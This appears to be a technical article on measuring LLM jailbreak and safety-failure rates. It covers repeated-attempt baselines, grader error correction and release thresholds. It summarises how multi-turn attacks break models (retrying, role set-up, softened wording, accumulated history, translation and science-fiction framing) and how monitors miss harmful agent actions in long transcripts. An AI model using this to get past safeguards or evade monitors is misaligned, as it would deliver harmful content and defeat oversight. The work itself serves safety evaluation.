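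Extra attempts alone can push a model past Cisco's proposed 15-point review threshold, so crossing it is not evidence that the conversation history had any effect. With five independent attempts per attack, this would happen to any model with a single-turn rate between about 4.2% and 85%. For GPT-5.2, for example, the formula predicts a 17-point rise. The rule may still be worth having, because a person who gets a harmful answer on the fifth try has still got it.

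The medical test TAF-MED uses fixed three-turn conversations. The models it tested failed on 26.4% of opening messages. If the three turns were independent attempts at that rate, 60.1% of conversations would include at least one failure, but the observed rate was 71.6%. The gap varies widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 97.2% of conversations, against a predicted 59.1%, while Llama 4 Maverick (90.9% predicted, 90.6% observed) and Grok 4.3 (38.2% predicted, 35.6% observed) did no worse than predicted.

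The models' answers in TAF-MED had so little randomness that three fresh attempts at the same opening message would mostly have returned the same answer. The failure rate for actual fresh attempts would therefore probably have been far below 60.1%, which would make the excess over fresh attempts larger than the apparent 11 points. Even a larger excess wouldn't show that the conversation history caused it, because the second and third messages also asked different questions from the first.

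### Why the formula gives an upper bound

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce a failure, but in practice their failure rates differ. If 100 prompts each fail 2% of the time, on average 9.6% of them will fail at least once in five attempts. If two of the prompts always fail and the other 98 never do, the average failure rate is still 2%, but only 2% of the prompts will ever fail, however many attempts are made.

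Real test sets fall between these extremes. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average over a mixed set of prompts is at least its value at the average p. The share of prompts that fail at least once in k attempts is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average failure rate per attempt. This bound holds when each prompt's attempts are independent and have the same chance of failure.

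To calculate how far below the bound the true figure lies, one needs a description of how the failure probability varies between prompts. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). When α is well below 1, most prompts have a failure probability close to zero and a few have a high one. The share of prompts that survive k attempts is then

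β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

With Claude Opus 4.5's mean of 2.19% and an assumed α of 0.1, β is about 4.47. The Beta calculation then gives 7.7% of prompts failing within five attempts, compared with 10.5% from the simple formula. After 100 attempts, the difference grows to about 28% compared with 89%.

The hazard also falls in this calculation, from 2.19% at the first attempt to 1.17% at the fifth, only because the vulnerable prompts fail early. A tester should therefore expect the hazard to fall over fresh attempts at a varied set of prompts, and even a level hazard in conversation may mean that something is raising it.

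For the same reason, the close match for Claude Opus 4.5 in Cisco's data does not prove that conversation had no effect. If α were 0.1, fresh attempts would account for 7.7 of the 11.16 points. The published averages aren't enough to determine α, because they don't show how failures were spread over prompts.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tests two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a public collection of safety prompts organised by risk category. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. The next table compares the observed share of prompts on which each model failed at least once with the shares predicted by the simple formula and by a Beta curve chosen to match the model's average failure rate and five-attempt result.

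| Model and number of attempts | Observed share of prompts with a failure | Simple formula | Beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 attempts | 13.5% | 32.3% | (matched) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 attempts | 27.3% | over 99.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, 5 attempts | 1.5% | 3.1% | (matched) |
| Gemma 3n E4B, 150 attempts | 5.1% | 61.2% | 3.7% |

For both models, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k already gives about twice the observed rate at five attempts, and at 150 it is useless as a forecast. The Beta curve comes much closer, though it is somewhat low both times. A team that uses the formula as its baseline will therefore have too high a threshold for conversations about a single goal and will miss real effects of conversation history. However, a multi-turn rate clearly above that baseline is hard to dismiss as the result of more attempts at the same risk.

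### Predicting many attempts from a few

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the Beta model into a prediction method. A tester makes n attempts at each prompt, counts the failures, and computes the α and β that make those counts most likely. This method treats the risk of a prompt with no failures in ten attempts as uncertain but probably low, whereas using the observed rate would set it to zero.

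When the number of attempts N is large, the share of prompts that survive is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The method that Feng and colleagues found most accurate in most cases starts from the share R(n) of prompts that failed within the n attempts actually made, and extrapolates:

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of prompts failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted share that fail within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%.

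They tested it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set, using two models, three automated attack methods and two graders, for 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request in every combination to establish the true rates. From samples of 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^N to each request's observed rate and averaging the results gave an error of 12.04 points.

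The second approach misses rare failures. A request that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, and the calculation would then treat it as permanently safe. Over 1,000 attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The ranking of two risks can also reverse as attempts accumulate, so a reviewer who relies on single-attempt scores may prioritize the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the curves Feng and colleagues fitted imply a single-attempt success rate of about 27% for one attack method and 15% for another. The second method was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the first.

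The Beta distribution gives no prompt a failure probability of exactly zero, so it predicts that every prompt will eventually produce a failure. That is false if a filter always blocks a certain request. Feng and colleagues checked the fit in all 12 combinations and found it acceptable in nine, marginal in one and poor in two. They attribute the misfits to borderline results or to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always produce a failure. To account for requests that can never produce one, they add a third parameter, the share π of such requests, so that the curve levels off at 1 − π.

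π is hard to estimate, since a request that never succeeds and one that succeeds once in a million attempts look the same after 100. The consequences were modest in these tests, where the two poor fits produced errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points and the marginal fit produced the largest error, 6 points. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates, so a developer should not treat the prediction as a ceiling. The method predicts only repeated fresh attempts under the tested conditions, and α and β have to be estimated again for a different set of requests.

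Feng and colleagues distinguish two cases that need different baselines. If someone picks a new request at random for each attempt, the simple formula is exact, because every attempt has the average chance of success. If they keep trying the same request, the Beta calculation applies. A user who asks about five unrelated things in one session is closer to the first case, while most multi-turn safety tests imitate someone who keeps rephrasing a refused request, which is closer to the second.

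### What repeated sampling reveals

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies an idea from engineering, where testers run a component under strain to make rare faults appear sooner. Here the strain comes from asking a model the same question many times and raising the temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

The main experiment used about 90 AIR-BENCH prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. For a conventional score, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0. For the stress test, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Broadwater's conference paper on the same method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via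 Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports about 225 prompts, which is too many for five per category.

Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly the same conventional scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% and GPT-OSS's was 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples can hide large differences in reliability.

The numbers alone don't support that explanation. More samples make an average more precise but don't change its expected value. The conventional score gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for one that avoids the harmful content without clearly refusing, and nothing for the rest. On that scale, the labels from the 100-answer run average 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS. Gemma should therefore also have scored about 0.88 with three answers per prompt, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.10 on the same prompts.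 Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the grading.

In the later and larger study by Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen's failure rate per answer was almost the same with five answers per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one observed failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. A small sample of answers can therefore give a good estimate of the overall failure rate and still miss half of the prompts on which the model can fail. The overall rate is enough to estimate how often users will meet a failure, but a reviewer looking for weak spots, or trying to predict what happens to people who retry, needs the number of prompts on which the model can fail.

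The comparison in the stress test also depends on the definition of failure. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed on 5.4% of answers and GPT-OSS on 1.3%. Adding answers that lack a clear refusal raises the figures to 19.5% and 1.7%. Adding incoherent text, which GPT-OSS produced in 6.1% of its answers, raises its figure to 7.8% and leaves Gemma's unchanged. The ratio between the two models goes from about 4 to 11, then down to 2.5. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, so a higher temperature does not always make a model fail more often.

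Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial but acknowledges that this is an approximation, because shared conditions on the provider's servers could make answers resemble each other. The expected number of failures in 100,000 similar requests is 100,000 times the failure rate, whether or not the answers are independent. However, independence does affect the uncertainty around that number and the chance that one person sees at least one failure in five tries.

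Because repeating every prompt 150 times is expensive, Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which prompts to keep testing among those that had passed the first five attempts. They trained a statistical model on the text of the prompts and the results of the first five answers, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Qwen had 4,923 of these prompts, and 790 of them failed in the 150-attempt run. The top-ranked tenth contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with about 10% expected in a random tenth. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well.

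This is a sensible way to look for failures, but it makes the sample unsuitable for estimating a rate, because the chosen prompts are riskier than the rest. It also misses most of the hidden failures, which fall outside the top tenth. The automated grader agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers, so some of the "hidden" failures may be grading errors, which had more chances to occur over 150 attempts.

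### The resampling control

No formula can replace running the extra attempts. In a resampling control, the tester takes each goal in the multi-turn test and makes one attempt per turn of the conversation, each in a new session. The same grader labels both arms, and a goal counts as failed if any attempt fails. The difference between the two any-turn rates is the part of the multi-turn rate that extra chances don't explain.

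If each fresh attempt repeats the opening prompt word for word, the conversation arm has two advantages over the control. The model has the earlier turns in its context, and the attacker can adapt to the model's answers. To separate these effects, the tester can add an arm in which the attacker sees all the earlier answers but the model receives only the newest prompt. If the model fails more often in the conversation arm than in this one, the difference comes from the history in its context. The control must also run at the product's temperature, because at temperature 0 identical prompts produce nearly identical answers, and the control will understate the risk from repeated attempts.

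The control is more precise if each prompt gets more fresh attempts than the conversation has turns. If a prompt failed in 2 of 20 fresh attempts, the chance that five attempts drawn at random from those 20 include a failure is 1 − C(18, 5)/C(20, 5), or 44.7%, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this figure over all prompts gives the five-attempt rate without any assumption about how risk varies between them. When the total number of attempts is limited, a simulation by Feng and colleagues suggests spreading them over many prompts. With 10,000 attempts in total, ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts gave the most stable estimate of α.

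The control does not show whether a failure rate is acceptable. Persistent users still get the harmful answers even if fresh attempts reproduce the whole multi-turn rate. In that case, though, reviewers know to work on the model's answers to single prompts, and that longer training conversations may not help much.

### Does the history itself matter?

Many comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn tests do not equalise the number of attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful goals in both and found more failures in conversations of up to six turns than on single prompts. This avoids a possible problem with Cisco's comparison, where the goals may have differed, but a conversation still gives the attacker more chances than a single prompt. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for breaking multi-turn attacks into their components, warns that one attack may beat another because of "simply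 a larger search budget".

The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded in 35% of single-turn attempts and 86% of five-turn conversations. The paper suggests that long interactions erode a model's defences. However, if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88.4% of the time, so the extra chances could account for the entire increase.

But 88.4% is an upper bound, and the real figure for fresh attempts could be far lower. If success rates followed a Beta distribution with the same mean and an α of 0.5, well within the range that Feng and colleagues found, the figure would be about 64%, leaving 22 percentage points for the effects of conversation. The two published numbers are therefore consistent with either no effect of conversation history or a large one.

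Experiments that change the history directly are more informative. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a multi-turn test called STAR, whose parts they could switch off one at a time. It allows up to seven turns, and a conversation counts as a failure if the grader, GPT-4o, gives any answer the worst mark. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, STAR produced a failure for 94% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

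They then removed one component at a time and recorded how far the failure rate fell.

| Component removed | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | 25.5 |
| Retrying after a setback | 19.7 |
| The role set up at the start | 17.8 |
| Adjusting to whether the last turn made progress | 14.7 |
| Softer wording of the request | 11.6 |

Removing the history turned each conversation into a series of separate single prompts, which is close to a resampling control. This caused the largest fall, and Li and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally rely on the accumulation of history. Yet without any history, about 68.5% of the goals still ended in a failure if the falls are in percentage points, or 70% if they are relative. A failure rate of only about 15% per prompt would produce that over seven independent attempts. So history had a substantial effect in this experiment,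 but repeated, well-prepared single prompts accounted for most of the failures.

A measurement inside the model supports this reading. In Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues tracked the strength of a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusal. It was 2.35 for the original harmful prompt, 0.13 after the first turn of the STAR conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the decline had happened by the end of the first turn, when there was still little conversation history. Li and colleagues remark that a failure does not require gradual erosion.

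Li and colleagues' cleanest evidence that history matters comes from an experiment in which they kept the final request identical and changed the conversation before it, so any change in the answer must come from the history. The model complied much less often when they reordered the earlier exchanges or cut some of them. They show the sizes of these effects only in a chart. In the long-dialogue study with fictional characters, by contrast, a longer history led to more refusals.

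This evidence is less conclusive for ordinary chats. In STAR, the experimenters decided which of the model's earlier answers stayed in the history and replaced some of them, so the model often read a conversation that had not happened in that form. Users of a chat product normally can't change the history this way, but a developer who sends the whole history with each request can.

In the swapping experiment, Li and colleagues also found that inserting a refusal into the history made the model comply less often with the final request, especially if the refusal came late or replaced the opening exchange. This effect may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer under pressure in the medical test by Sheoran and Hao. Starting a new chat removes that protection, so for a model that behaves this way, the resampling control can produce more failures than the conversation. In that case,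 a trigger that requires the multi-turn rate to exceed the control rate would never fire, however often people succeed by starting again.

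## Errors of the grader on long conversations

A resampling control gives both arms the same number of attempts and the same grader, but the grader may still make more mistakes in one arm. The grader reads one exchange at a time in the control and a transcript of many turns in the conversation arm. If the longer text leads it to flag acceptable answers as failures more often, the multi-turn failure rate rises even though the model behaves no differently.

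### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a model fails on 2% of answers and the grader catches 90% of those failures (its sensitivity). If the grader also wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, a specificity of 98%, the observed failure rate is 1.8% + 2.0%, or 3.8%. If it wrongly flags 5%, a specificity of 95%, the observed rate is 1.8% + 4.9%, or 6.7%. If the grader has the higher specificity on single prompts and the lower one on long transcripts, the tester will report that failures nearly doubled in conversation, even though the true rate was 2% in both settings.

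Specificity matters so much here because nearly all the answers are acceptable. Halving the sensitivity to 45% would only lower the observed rate from 3.8% to 2.9%. Sensitivity matters more in tests with many failures. At a true rate of 40% and a specificity of 98%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% lowers the observed rate from 37% to 25%, well below the true rate.

The any-turn failure rate compounds the grader's errors, because one wrongly flagged answer is enough to fail a conversation. If the errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to fail in 9.6% of five-turn conversations when the grader's specificity is 98%, and in 22.6% when it is 95%. If the specificity were 98% on the control and 95% on the conversations being tested, their failure rates would differ by 13 points without any real failures, which is close to Cisco's 15-point threshold.

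Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five* that studies almost always report how often a model grader agrees with people, not how many real defects it catches. If 2% of answers are failures, a grader that passes every answer agrees with people 98% of the time but catches none of the failures.

### The same requests under different evaluators

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show how much graders can disagree. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the same wording, to Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of the 100 answers passed the evaluator.

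| Evaluator | What counts as a success | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The answer picked by a separate scorer has a risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | The answer is not a refusal and is specific and convincing enough | 0% | 50% |
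| Informal manual review | One author's judgement | not reported | about 42% |

The three automated evaluators agreed completely when there was one answer per request and differed only with repetition, so a check on single answers would not have revealed the differences. Keyword matching counts some incoherent answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

Small error rates can produce such differences. If the manual review is right, 21 requests succeeded and 29 did not. A keyword matcher that wrongly flags 5% of answers would flag at least one of 100 answers for nearly all of those 29 requests. Qwen3-30B counted 25 successes, four more than the manual review, and an error rate of only 0.15% per acceptable answer would explain the difference. The manual count is itself a weak reference because it rests on one person's subjective criteria, and nobody has validated Qwen3-30B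 as an evaluator in this setting. Part of the disagreement is also about what "success" means, and a more accurate grader would not resolve that part.

In the main benchmark, the evaluators also disagreed about which attacks work. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 selected answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The fine-tuned classifier was more lenient than Qwen3-30B on translations, but it found no successes for an attack built on science-fiction scenarios, while Qwen3-30B found 37.3%. A grader's error rates therefore depend on the kind of answer it reads. Conversations and single prompts draw out different kinds of answers, so error rates could differ between multi-turn and single-turn tests even if the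 transcripts were equally long.

### What graders miss in long transcripts

The most direct evidence on length concerns graders that monitor coding agents, which are models that write and run software over long sessions. In *Classifier Context Rot*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Martin and Roger asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 whether transcripts contained a harmful action. The models missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless work were added before the same transcripts. In a related test, the models did worst on actions in the middle of a transcript. The study also found that periodic reminders of the task recovered part of the lost performance.

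This loss of sensitivity makes long conversations look safer than they are. Suppose a grader misses 3% of failures in short transcripts and, at the worst ratio in the study, 90% in long ones. With a specificity of 98%, it would report a true failure rate of 20% as 21% in the short transcripts and 3.6% in the long ones. A review trigger that relied on this grader would miss the decline it was meant to detect.

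Martin and Roger adjusted their instructions so that the models flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely. Their study therefore doesn't show whether specificity also falls as transcripts get longer, which could make the model being tested appear to get worse when it hasn't. Their transcripts are also far longer than ordinary chats.

Some graders can become unreliable even at shorter lengths. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop, so a tester has to check the actual grader at the lengths the test uses.

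One way to avoid the problem is to show the grader only the latest answer. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) did this in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, with three models scoring each answer from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). All three agreed on the four conversations that ended in a failure. They disagreed mostly about whether an answer was a firm refusal or a softer one, which does not change the failure count. The study had no human labels, so it measures the graders' agreement, not their accuracy.

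A grader that is given only the latest answer also cannot detect a failure that depends on an earlier message, and many of the failures in TAF-MED did. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a company's food-ordering assistant. Its automated grader could detect a reply in the wrong language, which is visible in one turn, but missed most errors that depended on several turns, such as losing track of the order.

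Some of those misses came from the scoring form and the company's software rather than from the grader's reading of the conversation. The grader wrote 114 notes describing problems with the order or its confirmation, but 113 of them were recorded under "brand voice" because the form had no suitable category. None affected the pass or fail decision, because the software did not connect that decision to the quality scores. Before attributing low sensitivity to conversation length, a tester should check that the form has a category for failures that span several turns and that recorded failures are included in the final count.

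### Correcting the observed rate

If the grader's error rates are known, the tester can solve the equation for p. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the long transcripts in the first example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 2%, which is the true failure rate.

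The corrected rate is accurate only if the error rates used to calculate it are accurate. If the tester corrects the long transcripts using the 98% specificity measured on single prompts, their corrected rate is 5.3%. The corrected rate for single prompts is 2%, so the spurious gap widens from 2.9 points before correction to 3.3 points after it. It widens because the correction divides by a number below 1, which enlarges any remaining mismatch. The tester therefore has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each band of conversation lengths.

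*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same mistake in comparisons between two models. On biology questions, the graders were much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the worse one.

Even with the right error rates, the correction adds uncertainty. Write r for the observed rate among n machine-graded conversations, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of failing and acceptable conversations that people have labelled to estimate them. The variance that Lee and colleagues give is then

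[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)².

If the true any-turn failure rate is 20% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for whole conversations, the uncorrected rate from 100 test conversations has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, centered on 22% instead of 20%. Correcting the rate with 200 human labels, 50 of them failures, centers the interval on 20% but widens it to about ±10 points.

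The correction fails when a grader does no better than chance, because sensitivity and specificity then sum to 1 and the formula divides by zero. It also fails when the grader flags nothing. This happened in 100 of the food-ordering conversations, where human reviewers found 23 defects. The corrected rate is negative if the observed rate is lower than the grader's estimated false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of automated reviews of scientific papers, sets negative rates to zero. Its grader wrongly flagged 3 of 94 labelled pairs, which is compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 9%.

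### How many human labels are enough

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for one length band, again for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The corrected figures assume that a quarter of the labelled conversations are failures and that the supply of machine-graded conversations is unlimited. "People alone" means that people label a random sample and the tester ignores the grader.

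| Human labels in the band | True rate 2%, corrected | True rate 2%, people alone | True rate 20%, corrected | True rate 20%, people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.7 points | ±2.7 | ±5.4 | ±7.8 |
| 200 | ±4.0 | ±1.9 | ±3.8 | ±5.5 |
| 500 | ±2.5 | ±1.2 | ±2.4 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | ±1.8 | ±0.9 | ±1.7 | ±2.5 |

About 200 labels per band are enough for a 15-point margin. With that many labels, and true rates of 2% in one band and 20% in the other, grader error makes the gap uncertain by about ±5.6 points, and the test conversations add further uncertainty. For a 5-point margin, the uncertainty from grader error is ±3.5 points with 500 labels per band and ±2.5 with 1,000, so a tester should plan for close to 1,000. These numbers assume one label per conversation, because several labels from the same conversation provide less information than the same number from different ones.

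At a true failure rate of 2%, the correction gives a worse estimate than ignoring the grader. According to a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 98% on both for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly. At a true rate of 20%, it would need about 89%. For a short, low-risk band, the tester may therefore do best to have people read a few hundred random conversations and use the automated grader only for searching.

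PPI++ avoids this choice. It starts with the failure rate in a random human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's average on that sample and its average on the whole test. The less informative the grader, the smaller the adjustment, which shrinks towards zero for a useless grader. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's confidence intervals contained the true failure rate about as often as stated, even with poor graders. PPI++ needs fresh human labels for every model and length band, but a careful tester would want these anyway.

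Which conversations a tester labels matters as much as how many. A tester who labels only flagged conversations can't estimate the grader's sensitivity, because the failures it missed are all among the unflagged ones. If 2% of conversations contain failures, a tester would have to read about 2,500 random conversations to find 50 failures. Labelling a larger share of flagged conversations than of unflagged ones saves work, as long as the tester weights each label by the inverse of that conversation's probability of being picked.

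### Blind grading

Graders, human or automated, can also be biased by knowing which model, version or test arm a transcript comes from. A grader who expects the new version or the attacked conversation to fail may mark a borderline answer as a failure. In blind grading, the tester removes anything that reveals this information and shuffles the transcripts.

*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, reports on 27 conversations of 12 turns each. Nine simulated users each talked to a model under three policies: regular prompts to keep the model grounded, a single safety instruction, or no intervention. The researchers removed the intervention prompts, the system messages and the model's reasoning from the transcripts, then had two GPT models score how far the tested model endorsed unsupported beliefs. The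 regular prompts lowered the average score by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73).

Liu and colleagues then checked whether the remaining text still revealed the policy. A simple classifier given only the masked answers identified the right policy 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They therefore call their evaluation prompt-masked rather than fully blinded. This result doesn't prove that the leak influenced the scores, but nobody would have known about the leak without the check, which takes little effort to run.

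Masking cannot hide length from a grader that needs the whole conversation, but a tester can measure the effect of length. The tester selects answers that people have already labelled and whose safety does not depend on earlier messages. The grader judges each answer twice, once alone and once at the end of a long harmless conversation. Any change in its verdicts comes from the added text. Testing a hundred acceptable answers would reveal a large loss of specificity, but would not reliably reveal a fall from 98% to 95%.

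## Testing the gap before release

The single-turn and multi-turn failure rates come from samples, so part of any gap between them is chance, even with a perfect grader. Two rules from the Cisco report show why a threshold has to allow for this. The first is Conley and Chang's proposed 15-point rule for manual review, which applies to gaps in either direction. The second would hold a new release for review if its failure rate on certain parts of the single-turn test is more than 3 points above the previous release's. Those parts are the three attack procedures and the three content types with the highest success rates, such as impersonation prompts and hate speech.

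### Where the 3 points and the 15 points come from

Conley and Chang chose 3 points because it exceeds the largest 95% half-width for any model's single-turn rate, 2.11 points for Nova Lite. They don't explain how they chose the 15-point threshold and report only that the rule flags eight of their 15 models. That result describes only the models they tested, and the same threshold could flag none or all of the next 15. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing a threshold on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, rather than picking a round number.

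The 3 points are based on the noise in a rate measured on the full set of prompts, but the rule applies to slices, which are much smaller. Nova Lite's half-width is 2.11 points on all 2,006 prompts. For a slice of 100 prompts with a failure rate of 30%, the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 9 points.

The rule also compares two releases, and both rates are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method for comparing two separate samples, which is to add the squared standard errors. For rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ independent trials, the 95% interval for the difference is

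(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With Nova Lite's rate and all 2,006 prompts in both releases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference has a half-width of 2.98 points, so a 3-point threshold would be about right for the whole prompt bank. With 100 prompts per slice and a rate of 30%, the half-width is 12.7 points. Even if nothing had changed between releases, such a slice would look more than 3 points worse about 29% of the time. With six independent slices, at least one would look that much worse about 88% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower because a prompt can belong to both a procedure slice and a content slice. Cisco's blog post also says that "any regression" on these slices holds a deployment. Taken literally, that rule would hold nearly every release.

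At a failure rate of 30%, each slice would need about 1,800 prompts per release to give a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points. That is nearly as many prompts as in Cisco's whole bank.

### Comparing two releases on the same prompts

A developer can reduce this noise by giving both releases the same prompts. Most prompts will get the same verdict both times, so only those whose verdict changes help show whether the failure rate has changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this idea. If the two releases are equally good, a changed verdict is as likely to be a new failure as a new success, so the number of new failures behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The test is an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test.

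Suppose a new release fails 13 of a slice's 100 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 6 that the old one failed. Its failure rate is 7 points higher, more than twice Cisco's 3-point threshold, but if each of the 19 changes were a coin toss, 13 or more would be failures about 8% of the time. Now suppose another release has 60 new failures and 30 new successes over all 2,006 prompts. Its failure rate is only 1.5 points higher, but chance would produce such a lopsided result about one time in a thousand. The 3-point rule would hold the first release and pass the second, even though the evidence that the failure rate rose is much stronger for the second.

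Kübler and colleagues tested accuracy on standard benchmarks, not safety, but they found the same problem with fixed thresholds. Running the same model twice with the same command changed 1.3% of the scores. One memory-saving change lowered a small model's accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. Their test gave a p-value of about 0.00002, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a 2-point threshold from earlier research would have missed it.

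They also show that the size of a difference depends on which prompts a test includes. Removing prompts that never flip saves money without weakening the evidence of a change, but it makes the difference in rates larger. If half the prompts never flip, removing them turns a 2-point rise into a 4-point rise. With a 3-point threshold for holding a release, the same model would pass on the full test and be held on the trimmed one.

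The same method works for the gap between single-turn and multi-turn tests if both tests use the same goals, as they do in a resampling control. Cisco's report doesn't state that its two banks use the same goals, so the formula for separate samples is the safer choice for its data.

### How far GPT-5.2 is above 15 points

GPT-5.2 failed on 4.74% of single prompts and 23.50% of multi-turn attacks, a gap of 18.8 points, so the 15-point rule flags the model. With 2,006 prompts and about 466 attacks (the average per model), the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points, which puts the gap 1.9 standard errors above 15. If the true gap were exactly 15 points, we would measure a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

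This calculation counts every attack as a separate piece of evidence, as do the half-widths that Conley and Chang report, although about 4.8 attacks shared each conversation. The usual correction is the design effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends it for safety tests, where many prompts come from the same few templates. With m attacks per conversation, it is

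1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike the outcomes are within a conversation than between conversations. At ρ = 0 the attacks are independent, and at ρ = 1 they all succeed or all fail together. The variance of the multi-turn rate is multiplied by the design effect, which is equivalent to dividing the number of attacks by it.

Cisco's report does not give ρ, so the table shows what happens to GPT-5.2's gap at several values.

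| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent attacks | Standard error of the gap | Standard errors above 15 | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 466 | 2.0 points | 1.9 | 14.8 to 22.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 338 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 14.1 to 23.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 218 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 13.1 to 24.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 142 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 to 25.8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 97 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 10.3 to 27.2 |

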